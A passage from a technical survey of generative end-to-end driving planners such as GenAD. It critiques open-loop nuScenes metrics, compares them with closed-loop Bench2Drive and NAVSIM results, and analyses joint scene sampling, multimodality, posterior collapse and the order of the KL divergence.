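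VAD's ablation adds to the doubt. When Jiang and colleagues removed the ego vector's access to the agents, VAD-Base's collision rate rose only from 0.22% to 0.26% under their averaging rule. Losing that information is evidently not always so damaging on this dataset.

It is also unclear why the latent space accounts for a quarter of the improvement. Adding it changes several things at once: the recorded futures shape an intermediate representation, a KL penalty ties the scene to that representation, and training adds noise. Any of these changes could improve a single plan even if the model never produced two different futures for one scene. Zheng and colleagues did not test a version with the same networks and no randomness.

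Havrylov and colleagues later found that the latent variable in PRISM, a related model, made its plans more accurate, but that drawing several samples for the same scene produced nearly identical trajectories. They attribute the gain mainly to *regularisation*, meaning that the noise and the penalty discourage the network from fitting accidental details of the training data, and they consider the model's value for representing uncertainty still unproven. GenAD's ablations are compatible with the same explanation, since an L2 error computed from one plan per scene doesn't show whether a model represents many possible futures or is a well-regularised model of one.

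## What the driving benchmarks measure

GenAD's lead over UniAD and VAD comes from an open-loop test on nuScenes, in which no car follows the plan. Other road users keep to their recorded paths even if the plan cuts in front of them. If the plan brakes where the human driver did not, the recorded car behind may drive through the ego vehicle, and the test counts a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

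The L2 error also treats any departure from the human driver's trajectory as a mistake. Suppose the driver overtakes a cyclist at 8 m/s, while the model plans to stay behind at 4 m/s. After three seconds the plan is 12 m behind the recorded position, although it is safe. A plan that otherwise follows the driver's trajectory but runs half a metre to the side and clips the kerb has an error of only 0.5 m.

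Errors in open-loop evaluation also don't accumulate from one plan to the next. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that even after a badly wrong plan, the next one starts again from the human's position. A planner that drifts sideways by 0.1 m every half second is only 0.6 m off at the end of each plan. The same drift would put the car 2 m to the side after ten seconds uncorrected on a real road. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) accordingly treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators and not as final evidence of driving quality.

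### How the scoring rules change the score

GenAD's two average L2 errors, 0.91 m and 0.52 m, come from applying different averaging rules to the same plans. The

 higher figure is the mean of the errors at one, two and three seconds. The lower follows VAD's rule, which first replaces each of those errors with the mean of all errors up to that time. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) traces the two rules to the official code of UniAD and VAD. *GenAD* reports results under both rules, so the errors at all six time steps can be calculated as about 0.20, 0.36, 0.57, 0.83, 1.17 and 1.55 m. The running means at one, two and three seconds are 0.28, 0.49 and 0.78 m, which average 0.52 m. VAD's rule gives the first second of the plan 61% of the weight and the last second only 11%. It therefore shrinks differences between models, which appear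 mostly late in the plan. UniAD's lead over VAD-Base is 0.19 m under UniAD's rule (1.03 m against 1.22 m) but 0.03 m under VAD's (0.69 m against 0.72 m).

Collision rates depend on similar choices. The usual software draws the road users onto a grid and checks whether the ego vehicle's outline touches an occupied cell. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that with 0.5 m cells, about 2% of the human drives register as collisions, although the recording cars hit nothing. With 0.6 m cells, the figure is 3%. Li and colleagues add that the software assumes the ego vehicle keeps the same heading throughout the plan, which is wrong in every turn.

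A planner can also lower its collision rate by crossing road boundaries more often, which the standard scores don't measure. When Li and colleagues switched on UniAD's final correction step, which moves the plan away from other road users, the collision rate fell from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the share of plans that crossed a road boundary rose from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Planners that cannot see

Zhai and colleagues tested how well a planner can score on nuScenes without seeing the road. Their model, AD-MLP, is a small, plain neural network that uses no camera or lidar data. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in the past four frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Under the running-mean rule, AD-MLP's average L2 error was 0.29 m, against 0.52 m for GenAD, and both models had a collision rate of 0.19%.

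Past positions alone gave an error of 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, velocity to 0.35 m, and the command to 0.29 m. The command reveals a little of the answer because the researchers derive it from the recording. It is "left" if the human driver ended up more than 2 m to the left within the next three seconds. This practice is common, so other models benefit from it too.

Li and colleagues objected to using past positions as input because a human driver, not the model, had produced them. Their version without this input still had an error of only 0.35 m. Even a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed had an error of only 0.83 m. These errors are low largely because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight.

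They then gave blank images to a version of VAD-Base whose planner receives the car's speed and acceleration directly. Its object detection score fell to zero, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images intact raised the error to 3.19 m. When all information about the car's own motion was removed, VAD-Base did use its cameras, and blank images raised the error from 1.25 m to 4.33 m.

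Some of GenAD's accuracy may come from data about the car's own motion, which can enter indirectly through the component that builds the bird's-eye view. In UniAD and VAD, that component receives the data as an input, and removing it there raised VAD-Base's error from 0.72 m to 1.25 m. GenAD builds its bird's-eye view in essentially the same way, and its ablations do not include a version without this input.

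*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* defends open-loop testing by arguing that the fault lies in the mix of scenes. Of the 6,019 validation samples, 5,309 go straight, 301 turn left and 409 turn right, and errors are clearly larger in the turns. That is a fair point, but the same breakdown weakens the published rankings, because an average over all samples mostly measures how well a model judges its speed on a straight road. UniAD's error is 0.21 m lower than VAD-Base's when going straight and 0.12 m lower in right turns, but the two are nearly equal in left turns, at 1.48 m and 1.47 m.

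### Bench2Drive

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang et al., 2024) offers a closed-loop alternative. The model drives 220 routes, each about 150 m long, in the CARLA simulator. Each route contains one of 44 types of hazard or interaction, such as merging, overtaking or an emergency stop. Other vehicles react to the ego vehicle, and its mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction and averaged over all $n$ routes:

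$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{RC}_i\prod_{j}p_{ij}.$$

Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7, so a car that finishes its route but does each once scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The *success rate* is the share of routes completed without any infraction.

GenAD's closed-loop figures come from its code repository. Those for UniAD and VAD come from the compilation in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The nuScenes column uses the stricter averaging rule, and its VAD result is for VAD-Base.

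| Model | nuScenes L2 error (m) | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAD | 0.91 | 44.81 | 15.9 |
| UniAD | 1.03 | 45.81 | 16.4 |
| VAD | 1.22 | 42.35 | 15.0 |

GenAD leads in open-loop tests but not in simulation, where UniAD's driving score is one point higher. The three models are best read as tied, however. Out of 220 routes, GenAD completed 35 without an infraction, UniAD 36 and VAD 33. Wang and colleagues report that driving scores differ by about 5 points between repeated runs of one model, which is more than the whole spread in the table. GenAD's repository lists three driving scores for VAD: 39.42, 42.35 and, from Zheng and colleagues' own rerun, 38.16.

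Part of the variation in scores also comes from the rules. One version of Bench2Drive multiplies the driving score by 0.7 for each instance of driving too slowly. The other reports slowness separately and allows more time, which raised Hydra-NeXt's score from 65.89 to 73.86. Developers also retrain their models on simulated recordings for Bench2Drive, so the comparison is of GenAD's design, not of the trained network that produced the nuScenes results.

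AD-MLP plans without camera input, so it should score poorly on a good driving benchmark. Its driving score of 18.05 is the lowest on the public *Bench2Drive* leaderboard.

All three older systems score far below current ones. The leaderboard lists ORION, which reuses GenAD's decoder, at 77.70, and the top entry, AlignDrive, at 89.07. The leaderboard omits some published results, such as SparseDriveV2's 89.15, which appears in Wang and colleagues' compilation.

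*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows that the differences between the older designs matter little. Its method keeps UniAD as the underlying network and adds modules that score possible speeds for the risk of a collision or of ignoring a traffic light or stop sign. The controller then picks one of the speeds scored as safe. This raises UniAD's driving score to 74.29 and its success rate to 49%. If the controller picks the highest safe speed instead of the median, the driving score falls to 69.53, a larger change than the gap between GenAD and VAD. UniAD's network evidently already contained most of the information needed to drive much better, but training it to imitate recorded drives had not resulted in that information being used.

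### NAVSIM and the link between the two kinds of test

NAVSIM is a compromise between replay and simulation. It uses real recordings and rolls out a single four-second plan, but scores the outcome by rules instead of by distance from the human drive. The score of one plan is

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}+5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}.$$

NC is zero if the plan causes a collision (or one half in milder cases), and DAC is zero if it leaves the drivable area, so either failure can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time before a possible collision, C whether the ride is comfortable, and EP how much progress the car makes. An otherwise faultless plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92, even if the human driver did something else, so waiting behind the cyclist no longer counts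 as a 12 m error. However, the other road users still follow their recorded paths, and errors have little time to build up in four seconds.

Wang and colleagues compared published results to find out which open-loop measures predict the Bench2Drive driving score. L2 error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score over seven methods. The correlation for a useful error measure would be close to −1, since a low error should go with a high score. With so few methods, −0.36 is indistinguishable from chance. UniAD had the lowest L2 error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score. NAVSIM's score was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight methods. Its progress component alone had a correlation of 0.83, and its collision component only 0.45, partly because nearly every method scores above 98% on collisions.

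The exception they discuss most is SafeDrive, which has the best collision record of the eight systems on NAVSIM but ranks fifth in closed-loop driving. They attribute the lower ranking to penalties for driving slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the driving scores in this comparison follow the version of Bench2Drive that reports slowness separately. Excessive caution could still lower its score by causing timeouts or deadlocks.

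NAVSIM scores also have little room left to improve. *iPad* (2025) reports a score of 93.5 for the best method in the comparison and 89.1 for a hand-written planner given perfect knowledge of its surroundings.

Open-loop error is more informative for comparing models within one family than across families. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as researchers scaled up the data and computing power of a single architecture, but this relationship did not hold across architectures. This suggests that GenAD's ablations, which compare variants of one network, may be more reliable than its ranking against UniAD, although ablations remove components rather than change scale.

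### Does more realistic traffic produce a better driver?

A closed-loop simulator needs software to drive the other cars, and generative trajectory models are natural candidates. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (October 2026) tested the assumption that the most human-like model is also the best one to train against.

Researchers built eight models of motorway drivers. Three were rule-based models fitted to German motorway recordings, three were neural networks trained on the same recordings (one of them inspired by Trajectron++), and two accelerated and steered at random. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for fast and safe driving, to train one policy for a simulated car in each kind of traffic, and tested every policy in all eight kinds. They repeated the experiment with six models of a person handing an object to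 a robot.

No measure of realism reliably identified the best training partner. One measure averaged the KL divergence between real and simulated behaviour over features such as speed and acceleration. The model that scored best on this measure was the best training partner of the eight on the motorway but the worst of the six in the handover task. Other measures gave different results depending on technical settings, such as the size of the network that compressed the trajectories before the comparison.

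Policies trained in the same kind of traffic they were tested in did not always do best. In traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule-based model, the policy trained in that traffic earned an average reward of 26.9. Five policies trained in other traffic earned more, including all three trained among drivers controlled by neural networks. Those networks imitated people poorly, with crash rates between 45% and 63%. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues suspect that training in difficult traffic produces a more robust policy, provided the traffic has some structure, since training among random drivers worked badly.

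None of the neural networks drove competently, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a good generative traffic model would perform, and it does not show that realism is useless. The overall ranking also averages over all eight kinds of traffic, including the random drivers, which favours policies that can cope with erratic behaviour. The result in the Intelligent Driver Model's traffic is not affected by this averaging, and it is enough to refute the assumption that the most accurate model of other drivers is always the best one to learn from.

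## Futures in which all road users fit together

The benchmarks described so far score the ego vehicle's plan, but don't test whether a model's forecasts for the other road users are compatible with each other or with that plan. A forecast can contain trajectories that are each realistic but could not all happen together.

### Two cars at a narrow crossing

Suppose cars A and B approach a crossing that has room for only one of them. One goes and the other yields, and each order has probability 0.5. The *joint distribution* gives a probability for every combination:

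| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0 | 0.5 |
| A yields | 0.5 | 0 |

The *marginal distribution* of one car's actions leaves out what the other car does. Here, each car goes with probability 0.5 and yields with probability 0.5.

A program that samples each car independently from these marginals gives every cell of the table a probability of 0.25. In 25% of draws both cars go and collide, and in another 25% both wait and traffic stops. Half of the sampled futures are wrong even though both marginals are exactly right, so improving the forecast for each car would not help. In a scene with five such pairs, only one draw in 32 would get all five right.

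The problem shrinks as the scene makes it clearer who will go first. If A goes first with probability $p$, independent sampling produces a collision with probability $p(1-p)$ and a standstill equally often. Each probability falls from a maximum of 25% at $p=0.5$ to 9% at $p=0.9$ and about 1% at $p=0.99$.

### What "joint" can mean

Researchers use "joint" in different senses. Some mean that one objective trains the prediction and planning networks together. Others mean that one pass through the network outputs every road user's trajectory. A model with both properties can still sample the trajectories of road users A and B independently. To get their crossing right, a model must draw all the trajectories from one joint distribution, so that B yields whenever A goes. One such draw is called a *scene sample*.

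There are several ways to build a joint distribution over the agents' futures. The end-to-end planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) uses a fixed set of scene modes, each with its own probability and a trajectory for every agent. The models in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) move eight agents forward one time step at a time. The agents' actions are independent within a step but depend on everything all the agents did before, so one agent can respond to another's move at the next step. Casas and colleagues put the dependence between agents into the latent variable and the decoder to avoid sampling step by step, which is slow and accumulates errors.

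### The implicit latent variable model

Their model treats the scene as a graph in which every agent is a node with a link to every other agent. The latent variable has one part per agent, $Z=(z_1,\dots,z_N)$, so its capacity grows with the amount of traffic. The model produces a future in five steps:

1. A perception network takes lidar data and a map, detects the agents, and describes each one with a vector $x_n$ of 512 numbers.
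2. The conditional prior runs a round of *message passing*. Each node receives a message from every other node, based on both agents' vectors and relative positions, and updates its own state. The network then outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 64 components of $z_n$.
3. The program draws each $z_n$ from its own Gaussian.
4. The decoder attaches $z_n$ to $x_n$ at each node and runs another round of message passing, which mixes all the sampled parts.
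5. From each updated node, the decoder computes ten waypoints covering the next five seconds.

The draws in step 3 are independent given the scene, so the coordination happens in step 4. At the crossing, the decoder could learn the rule that the car with the larger $z$ goes first. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, A goes first half the time and the two cars never go at the same time. A decoder that processed each car separately could not apply this rule, because A's trajectory would not depend on $z_B$.

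The coordination also depends on the decoder being deterministic. If it output a Gaussian for every waypoint, sampling would add independent noise to each car's trajectory after the mixing. The drawback of a deterministic decoder is that the model has no formula for the probability of a given future, which is why Casas and colleagues call the distribution implicit. The training objective replaces the log-probability with the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. With a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.05, this loss is equivalent for small errors to assuming Gaussian noise around the decoder's output with a variance of $\beta/2$, or 0.025 m². The standard deviation is then about 16 cm (the paper's figure of 2.5 cm treats the variance as a length), which is small for a car that may travel 50 m in five seconds.

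### Scoring whole scenes

The usual best-of-K error picks the best sample for each agent separately, which can hide impossible combinations. Suppose that car A went and car B yielded, and that a model produces two samples, one in which both cars go and one in which both yield. A's trajectory is correct in the first sample and B's is correct in the second, so the per-agent error is zero, although neither future could have happened.

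Casas and colleagues therefore defined versions that must use the same scene sample for everyone:

$$\mathrm{minSADE}=\min_{s}\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|y_{n,s}^t-\hat y_n^t\big\|,$$

where $\hat y_n^t$ is agent $n$'s recorded position at time step $t$, $s$ runs over the samples, $N$ is the number of agents and $T$ the number of time steps. The minSFDE uses only the last time step. In the example it is 10 m, since either sample is right about one car and 20 m off for the other. The meanSADE and meanSFDE average over all the samples, so absurd ones worsen the score.

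The *scene collision rate* is the share of sampled trajectories that overlap another trajectory in the same scene sample. It counts each colliding pair only once, so independent sampling at the crossing would give a rate of 12.5%. It leaves out standstills, which can show up only in the displacement errors.

### Fewer collisions between forecasts

The main test used 15 scene samples per forecast on ATG4D, a set of recordings from several North American cities. ESP, which predicts each agent's next position from its neighbours' previous ones, was the strongest earlier model on collisions. The table also lists versions of the new model, each with one part changed.

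| Model | Scene collision rate (%) | minSFDE (m) | meanSFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP | 2.67 | 1.91 | 2.84 |
| Complete latent variable model | 0.70 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Fixed instead of learned prior | 1.10 | 1.53 | 2.43 |
| No mixing in prior and posterior encoder | 1.03 | 1.57 | 2.42 |
| No mixing in decoder | 1.52 | 1.67 | 2.44 |
| No mixing in any of the three | 1.74 | 1.66 | 2.43 |
| Decoder with a Gaussian per waypoint | 8.46 | 2.66 | 4.17 |

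These rates are per trajectory. In a scene with 20 vehicles, 0.70% means about one counted collision in every seven scene samples, and ESP's 2.67% means about one in every two. The researchers rebuilt all the earlier models on their own perception network, which makes the comparison fairer but also dependent on how well they adapted each model. On nuScenes the new model's collision rate was higher, at 1.91%, though still the lowest in the comparison. Its minSFDE there was only 2 cm better than the strongest earlier model's.

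Removing the mixing from the decoder more than doubled the collision rate, as one would expect if the decoder coordinates the agents. But the version with no mixing anywhere still did better than ESP. Nearly half of the improvement over ESP, 0.93 of 1.97 percentage points, therefore does not depend on exchange between the agents' latent parts. Each agent's vector already describes a wide area around it, and precise trajectories that keep to their lanes seldom collide, however the program samples them.

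The Gaussian decoder did worse than every earlier model. Uncoordinated noise is a plausible cause, but this version also had a different training loss and much less accurate individual trajectories, so lost coordination can't explain all of the increase to 8.46%.

A low collision rate also doesn't prove that the joint distribution is good. When Casas and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.5 or 1, the rate fell to 0.64%, but the model predicted only one future. At the crossing, a model that always predicted that A would go first would never produce a collision, but it would be wrong half the time.

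A separate planner also used the forecasts to choose the ego trajectory with the lowest expected cost over 50 samples. In an open-loop test over five seconds, 2.64% of its plans led to a collision, compared with 3.10% to 4.94% when it used the other forecasters. The car made about as much progress as it did with those forecasters, so the lower collision rate did not come from more timid driving.

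This planner did not use the joint structure, however. It treated each vehicle's sampled trajectories as obstacles and ignored the ego trajectory in each scene sample. If the cost of a plan $\tau$ is a sum of one term per vehicle, then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_n c_n(\tau,y_n)\Big]=\sum_n\mathbb E\big[c_n(\tau,y_n)\big],$$

and the right-hand side depends only on the marginals. Shuffling A's trajectories among the scene samples would leave the plan unchanged. The safer plans are then a result of better marginals. Casas and colleagues found that the other models' forecasts often spread over so much of the road that the planner had no safe path left. Their successor system, LookOut, was designed to plan with whole scenes.

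### GenAD's separate draws

GenAD trains prediction and planning together and produces all trajectories at the same time. As published, though, it draws each road user's $z$ separately and decodes it separately. Given the camera images $x$, its distribution over futures is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N\mid x)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}\int p(y_n\mid z_n)\,p(z_n\mid x)\,dz_n,$$

which is a product of marginals. The *GenAD* paper does speak of factorising a joint distribution, but it means the successive waypoints of one trajectory.

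GenAD's trajectories can agree only through the scene features that their tokens share. If the images show B braking, both cars' tokens can reflect it, and the forecasts will match. If each car is equally likely to go first and GenAD gets both marginals right, both cars go in a quarter of its draws. It can avoid this only by understating the uncertainty, for example by always predicting that A goes first. The collision penalty in training doesn't couple the draws, because it applies to reconstructed recordings, where the order is already fixed.

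In the table above, GenAD most resembles the version without mixing in the decoder, since both mix information only before the draw. Its decoder is deterministic, so it avoids the noise of the Gaussian version. Its paper reports collision rates only for the ego vehicle's plan, so how often its sampled trajectories collide with each other is unknown.

Casas and colleagues also concluded that shared features are not enough. They based this on an earlier model whose agents exchanged features but had independent outputs, and which had a collision rate of 8.19%. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (2026) makes the same observation about two older forecasters in motorway traffic.

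### Newer tests of scene consistency

Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) re-examine the latent variable approach most directly in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*. They built several joint forecasters on the same base network and tested them on Argoverse 2, a collection of 250,000 short traffic recordings. Each model predicted six possible futures over the next six seconds. The simplest method, recombination, needs no joint training. It multiplies the probabilities of separately predicted trajectories and keeps the six most probable combinations.

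| Method | minSFDE (m) | Actor collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recombined marginals | 2.46 | 0.94 |
| Scene-level training loss | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| Scene-level loss, transformer decoder | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| CVAE, $\beta=0.05$ | 2.06 | 1.65 |
| CVAE, $\beta=0.5$ | 2.09 | 1.21 |

The CVAE, which follows the design of Casas and colleagues, had the lowest displacement errors but the most collisions. In 2020 the same approach did best on both measures, but the competing models sampled agents independently or step by step. Konstantinidis and colleagues suspect that drawing the agents' latent variables from a loosely constrained prior sometimes produces unrealistic combinations, which the decoder does not correct. They suggest trying a single latent variable for the whole scene. The pedestrian model SocialGAN already shared one latent variable among all its decoders in 2018, according to *Recent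 Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025).

Recombined marginals did surprisingly well, given that multiplying probabilities fails at the crossing. One likely reason is that such crossings are rare, so a score averaged over all traffic mostly reflects vehicles that don't get in each other's way. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) searched nuScenes for pairs of vehicles whose paths meet within six seconds of each other. They found 351 among 16,756 pairs, or 2.1%.

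Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, asked whether consistency affects what the car does. His forecaster predicted six scenes, each pairing an ego trajectory with a future for the surrounding traffic. One scene simply assumed constant velocity and the other five were learned. For comparison, he paired every learned ego trajectory $i$ with every learned traffic future $j$, with probability

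$$q_{ij}=\frac{p_i\,p_j}{L},\qquad L=\sum_{m=1}^{5}p_m .$$

Removing the learned pairing leaves both marginals unchanged, so every per-agent score stays the same. The planner gave more weight to scenes whose ego trajectory was close to the plan being evaluated. Across 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenarios and twelve training runs, removing the pairing changed 3.0% of the planner's choices, or 8.1% when the planner favored close matches more strongly.

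The learned pairing did not clearly improve those choices. With the sharper weighting, the version without pairing did somewhat better against the recorded traffic, mainly because it spread its weight over more traffic futures. However, Wang's forecaster was small, its six scenes were very similar, with endpoints typically less than a metre apart, and the recorded traffic could not react to the plan. The experiment shows that pairing can change a decision in a way that would not be visible in per-agent scores, but it is a weak test of how much a good joint model could help.

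Hugenholtz and colleagues directly tested whether AgentFormer, which predicts five joint futures for all vehicles, correctly predicts who goes first in the 41 critical pairs in the nuScenes validation set. Its most probable future had the correct order in 74.0% of time steps, while assuming constant speed and heading gave the correct order in 80.6%. In 69.8% of time steps, AgentFormer missed an order that was still physically possible, because the same car went first in all five futures.

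## Whether the samples differ: multimodality and collapse

As AgentFormer's missed orders show, a model can draw many samples and still commit to one outcome.

### What multimodality requires

A multimodal model must meet three separate requirements: its networks can represent more than one mode, its samples contain those modes after training, and each mode appears about as often as it does on the road.

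Suppose nine in ten drivers pass the obstacle from the earlier example on the left and one in ten on the right. A model that samples only left-hand passes has lost a mode, even if the same networks could produce both with different weights. If a model instead samples each side half the time, it covers both modes but makes the right-hand pass five times too common, and a planner that weighs risks by their frequency will give that pass too much weight.

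The *GenAD* paper argues that sampling from its learned distributions can produce different possible futures. It reports no measure of how much the samples differ or how often each kind of future occurs.

### Two manoeuvres from one Gaussian

GenAD, PRISM and the model by Casas and colleagues all draw $z$ from a Gaussian, which has a single peak. The decoded trajectories can still have several, because the decoder is nonlinear. Suppose $z$ has a standard normal distribution and the decoder returns the sideways position

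$$y=2\tanh(10z).$$

The function tanh rises steeply from −1 to +1 around zero and is almost flat elsewhere. About 84% of draws therefore end within roughly 7 cm of either −2 m or +2 m, split evenly between the two. A linear decoder could not produce these two clusters, because stretching and shifting a Gaussian gives another Gaussian.

About 4% of the draws end within 1 m of the obstacle's centre. A continuous decoder has to pass through every position between −2 and +2, so it can make such draws rarer by changing more steeply, but it can't eliminate them.

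The prior controls how often each manoeuvre is sampled. If its mean moves from 0 to −1.28, 90% of the draws are negative and go left. A Gaussian prior can thus produce both modes in the right proportions, as long as it straddles the boundary between the values of $z$ that decode to "left" and those that decode to "right". If nearly all of its mass lies on one side, nearly every sample shows the same manoeuvre.

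### What the error measures reward

The usual scores do not test whether the frequencies are right. In the example where nine in ten drivers pass on the left, suppose a sample has an error of 0 m if it passes on the same side as the recorded driver and 4 m otherwise. The table gives the expected scores of three models, and lower is better in every column.

| Share of samples going right | Error of one sample (m) | Best-of-6 error (m) | Energy distance (m) |
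|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10%, as on the road | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.06 | 2.00 |

Scoring one sample favours the model that never goes to the right. The best-of-6 error favours the model that splits its samples evenly, because a rare mode only improves this score if it appears among the six samples. A model tuned to the best-of-6 error alone would go to the right in about 39% of its samples, nearly four times the true rate.

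The last column is the *generalised energy distance*, which does favour the correct frequencies here. With one recorded future $y$ and two independent samples $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$, it is

$$2\,\mathbb E[d(\hat y,y)]-\mathbb E[d(\hat y,\hat y')],$$

where $d$ is the distance between two futures. The first term penalises samples far from the recording, and the second gives credit for samples that differ from each other. Hu, Murez and colleagues (2021), in *FIERY*, report this measure for a camera-based model that forecasts top-down maps of where vehicles will be over the next two seconds. Most of the trajectory models discussed so far report only displacement errors and collision rates. Liu and Olaverri-Monreal leave tests of likelihood and calibration, which would check the predicted probabilities, to future work.

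### How the latent variable stops mattering

In *posterior collapse*, the posterior encoder returns nearly the same distribution regardless of the recorded future. The KL penalty falls to zero, and the decoder predicts from the scene alone. Collapse is most likely early in training, before the decoder has learned to use $z$. At that stage, encoding information about the future in $z$ raises the KL penalty without improving the reconstruction, so the encoder learns to leave it out. The decoder then has no useful information in $z$ to learn from, and the collapse can persist.

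Collapse can also be the best solution to the training problem. Take a decoder with a standard deviation of 0.3 m and drivers who pass 2 m to either side with equal probability. Compared with a prediction of 0 m, knowing the side raises the log-probability of the recorded position by

$$\frac{2^2}{2\times0.3^2}\approx 22\ \text{nats},$$

and it costs only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, in KL penalty. If the two paths are only 0.2 m from the centre, the same knowledge is worth 0.22 nats and still costs 0.69, so the ELBO is higher when the model ignores the difference. With a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.1 the cost drops to 0.07 nats, and encoding the side becomes worthwhile again. This is one reason why researchers use small weights, and it fits the finding by Casas and colleagues that their model predicted a single future once they raised $\beta$ to 0.5.

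Samples can be nearly identical either because the decoder ignores $z$ or because the conditional prior is so narrow that all its draws decode alike. Feeding the decoder widely spaced values of $z$ would distinguish the two cases. If the trajectories then differ, the decoder uses $z$ and the prior is too narrow. In GenAD, only a narrow prior could make the samples nearly identical, since the decoder has no input other than $z$.

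Varied samples don't rule out collapse either. Liu and Olaverri-Monreal's decoder outputs a Gaussian for each pedestrian's position, and they evaluate it with 20 samples from the predicted distribution. Output noise would make these samples differ even if $z$ carried no information, so a good best-of-20 score cannot show that the model uses $z$.

### The order of the KL divergence

The width of the conditional prior depends on which distribution comes first in the KL divergence. Suppose drivers in one kind of scene yield half the time and go first otherwise. The posterior encoder returns $\mathcal N(-2,\,0.25)$ for a driver who yielded and $\mathcal N(+2,\,0.25)$ for one who went first, where the second number is the variance. The conditional prior takes only the scene as input, so it must return the same Gaussian, $\mathcal N(m,s^2)$, in both cases.

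The ELBO puts the posterior first. Averaged over the two cases, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{s^2}{0.25}+\frac{0.25+4+m^2}{s^2}-1\right].$$

It is smallest at $m=0$ and $s^2=4.25$, which gives a prior wide enough to cover both posteriors. With the prior first, the average is

$$\tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{0.25}{s^2}+\frac{s^2+4+m^2}{0.25}-1\right].$$

The minimum is now at $m=0$ and $s^2=0.25$. This prior is as narrow as either posterior and lies between them, so it covers neither. The results differ because the first expression penalises a prior that gives little probability to values of $z$ inferred from recorded futures, while the second penalises a prior that produces values that are unlikely given even one of those futures.

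Neither solution is ideal. The decoder received most of its training near the posteriors' centres, −2 and +2, but only 24% of draws from the wide prior and 0.3% from the narrow prior fall within 0.5 of either centre. Another 37% of the wide prior's draws fall within 1 of the midpoint. The decoder had hardly any training in the region where the remaining draws fall, so what the car does depends on how the decoder behaves there. If it switches sharply at zero from yielding to going, the narrow prior still produces each manoeuvre half the time. If the change is gradual, most samples will show the car doing something in between, such as rolling halfway into the crossing.

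*GenAD* puts the scene-based distribution first in the KL divergence, the order that gives the narrow prior, and presents the term only as a way to match the two distributions. The example is not enough to determine how GenAD behaves, because it holds the posteriors fixed. In training they also move, and the order of the KL divergence affects how strongly it pushes them together. If each posterior's mean lies $r$ posterior standard deviations from the midpoint, the best possible Gaussian prior leaves a penalty of $\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)$ in the ELBO's order and $\tfrac12r^2$ in the reversed order.

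| Distance from midpoint, $r$ | Posterior first (nats) | Prior first (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 4, as in the example | 1.42 | 8.00 |

The reversed order penalizes well-separated futures much more heavily, which pushes the encoder harder to merge them. The reconstruction loss pushes the other way, because the decoder can't reliably distinguish yielding from going when their posteriors overlap. The balance depends on the scale of the losses and can only be found by measuring the trained model's samples.

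Other driving models use the ELBO's order deliberately. Hu, Cotter and colleagues (2020) call it "mode-covering" in *Probabilistic Future Prediction for Video Scene Understanding* and explain how a model can learn several futures when each recording shows only one. No two recordings have exactly the same past, but a trained network leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the colour of the cars. It therefore represents similar situations in similar ways, and training fits nearly the same prior to their different outcomes. *FIERY* uses the same loss.

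Such a model can perform better even if its samples don't vary. In the 2020 system, the network that controls speed and steering receives the scene features but not $z$, so the sampled futures can influence the driving only through their effect on those features during training. In *FIERY*, the version with a latent variable scored 50.2 for detecting and tracking vehicles in the near future within a 30 m square, against 48.3 for a deterministic version. In a 100 m square the scores were 29.9 and 28.5. These gains are small enough that steadier training alone could explain them.

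### Better plans from nearly identical samples

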